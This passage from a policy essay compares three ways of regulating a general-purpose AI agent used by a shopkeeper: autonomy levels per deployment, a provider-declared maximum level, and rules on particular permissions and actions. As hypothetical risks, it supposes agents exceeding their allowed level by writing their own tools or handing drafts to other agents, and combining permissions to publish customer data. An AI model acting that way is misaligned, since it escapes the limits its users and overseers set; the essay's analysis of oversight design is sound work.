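SAE International avoids much of the problem the board describes by classifying features instead of whole cars, so a defender of levels could reply that the board's criticism applies only to levels for whole systems. But classifying features is harder for a general-purpose agent. A carmaker designs a small number of features and knows what they are before sale, whereas the shopkeeper can give her agent a new function by typing a sentence.

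### Three possible rules for the same agent

No law discussed here attaches duties to the five agent levels, so the comparison below uses an invented law. It requires a log of the agent's actions at every level. From L4, it also requires a tested way to undo the agent's changes where possible. At L5, it adds an outside assessment and compulsory insurance.

| | A level for each deployment | The highest level the agent can reach | No levels |
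|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | L2: log | L5: all four duties | Approval before sending, and a log |
| Changing live code | L4: log and a way to undo changes | L5: all four duties | Tests, a backup, and approval for irreversible changes |
| Buying stock | L5: all four duties | L5: all four duties | Spending limit, approved suppliers and a log |
| Who declares | The shopkeeper | The provider | Nobody declares a level; the provider documents the controls and the shopkeeper sets limits |
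| The user adds a tool | She reviews the level | It stays at L5, but the provider may need a new assessment | The tool starts with no permissions |
| The agent delegates | She classifies the whole chain | The highest level in the chain counts | The second agent gets no more authority than the first |

### A level for each deployment

The best argument for the first rule is its accuracy. The shopkeeper knows which accounts the agent can use and whether she will be available, but the provider often does not. Drafting her emails brings only a light duty, while making purchases unattended brings heavy ones. Hacker and Holweg likewise argue that agents need testing in the setting where they will work, because risk depends more on the use than on the model's design.

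The main problem is that nobody could keep the declarations up to date. Suppose the shopkeeper connects a payment tool so the agent can refund unhappy customers. If she approves every refund, the job stays at L2. If the agent pays small refunds by itself, the job moves to L4 or L5, and she may not realise that switching to a more convenient setting has brought new duties.

If a million users each changed their deployment once a week, they would owe 52 million new declarations a year. Checking only 1% of those would mean 520,000 reviews. At 500 reviews per inspector, a regulator would need 1,040 inspectors for this task alone. (All the starting figures are invented.)

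The agent's own program could handle much of the paperwork. It can record which tools are connected and which actions need approval, and it could update the level automatically. This would make the first rule much more practical, although the program still could not detect whether the shopkeeper read an email before approving it.

Delegation makes it harder to assign a level. Suppose the agent asks another company's purchasing agent to find a supplier and place the order. If the second agent is assessed separately, its only user is the first agent. For high-risk uses, the Commission's draft guidelines take a better approach and treat linked agents as one system if together they serve such a use. If a law did the same for autonomy levels, the whole purchase would be L5, because no person supervises any part of it.

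The shopkeeper would still need to know that the second agent exists, and she can hardly declare a level for a chain of agents that her own agent puts together while she is on a plane. Interface warns that delegation can greatly increase the number of parties who may be responsible for a harm.

### The highest level the agent can reach

The second rule makes the provider declare L5 once, before release, because a customer can let the agent buy things unattended. This follows EASA's practice of classifying a system by its full capability. The strongest argument for the rule is that users cannot exceed the declared level, however many approvals they turn off. The rule also places the duty on a company that a regulator can find and inspect.

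A provider that wanted a lower level would have to remove or lock the more autonomous functions. For example, it could sell an edition that drafts emails but cannot send them. An inspector could test whether the lock works, which would provide much better evidence than a promise about intended use.

The AI Act already has one category based on capability. Hacker and Holweg note that an agent counts as a "general-purpose AI system" if it can serve many purposes, even when a customer restricts it to one. But the category adds few duties of its own. Hacker and Holweg also consider special rules for widely used "base agents". These rules would address shared risks once instead of leaving them to every customer, but they conclude that there is no urgent need because the AI Act already regulates the underlying models.

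The second rule's main failure is that it would put almost every general-purpose agent at L5. The shopkeeper's email drafts and her unattended purchases would then have the same level. If four out of five customers only drafted emails and the provider charged everyone equally, those customers would pay 80% of the cost of assessing and insuring actions they never allowed.

Agents at the top level can also differ greatly in risk. If the shopkeeper replaces the €2,000 budget with access to the company's bank account, the agent stays at L5. A regulator could require a new assessment whenever someone adds a tool, but it would then be regulating access to tools, and the level would add little.

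It may also be impossible to say what an agent's highest level is. CERNAI points out that a coding agent can combine actions in ways that no developer anticipated, and that its possible behaviours approach "whatever is computable". Such an agent might write a tool that its provider never supplied. An agent restricted to drafting could also exceed its level by passing a draft to another agent that can send it. To be safe, the provider would have to declare L5 for anything that can run code or call other agents, and the declaration would reveal little more than that the system can do one of these things.

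### Permissions, actions and consequences

The third rule would set legal conditions for particular actions, such as sending a message, changing a live system or spending money, instead of assigning the agent a level. The conditions would be stricter where the damage could be large or irreversible. The strongest argument for this rule is that the duties depend on the harm that could result. If the agent were given a bank account in place of the small budget, stricter conditions would apply immediately, even though the user's role had not changed.

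Hacker and Holweg propose something similar for contracts. Suppose a shopkeeper privately tells her agent to spend no more than €2,000, and the agent then misreads a stock report and orders €20,000 of goods. They favour a rule under which the order would still bind her, because the supplier had no reason to know about the limit. But they would also let her attach a standard certificate of authority, which they call an "authority traffic light". It would use colours for people and include data that the supplier's software could read. An order above the stated limit would then not bind her.

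A Canadian case shows the need for such a signal. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal held the airline liable. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the chatbot could have carried a notice that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts. The notice might have protected the airline, but it would have been worse for a customer who had reasonably believed the answer.

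They would also ban agents from making some contracts, perhaps including those above €1 million. The law already limits human representatives in this way. Under German commercial law, for example, a business's general agent has no authority to sell the whole business or its land.

This rule makes both changes to the shopkeeper's agent easier to handle. The agent can't use a new refund tool until she permits it, and the conditions for payments apply as soon as she does. When the agent delegates, it can pass on no more authority than it has. The limit has to cover the whole chain, because five helpers with separate €2,000 budgets could together spend €10,000 without any helper exceeding its own limit.

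The main failure is that harmless permissions can be dangerous together. The shopkeeper lets the agent read customer records so that it can answer emails, and lets it edit the website. With both permissions, it can publish every customer's address. An agent with 30 permissions has 435 pairs of permissions and 4,060 groups of three, so a reviewer who approves each permission separately will miss most of the ways they can interact.

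Stopping the agent may not undo the harm either. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents* points out that orders and transactions may have no "safe state" to return to. Suppose the agent has ordered from a new supplier but not yet cancelled the same order with the old one. If the shopkeeper stops it then, she pays for both. A car can usually pull over, but the agent may need to finish or reverse several steps before it can stop safely.

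The traffic light does reintroduce levels, but each grade would describe the agent's authority to take a particular kind of action, and the other party could check it. The Defense Science Board's objection is much weaker against such grades.

The third rule therefore suits the shopkeeper's agent best, provided that someone also reviews risky combinations. A regulator could require that review when an agent gains both access to private data and a way to send or publish it. An autonomy level could still be useful for a single deployment, such as the stock purchases, as long as the tools, budget and delegation rules stay fixed. They aren't fixed when the agent is sold, so a single level for the product would be wrong for many of its uses or too broad to guide anyone.
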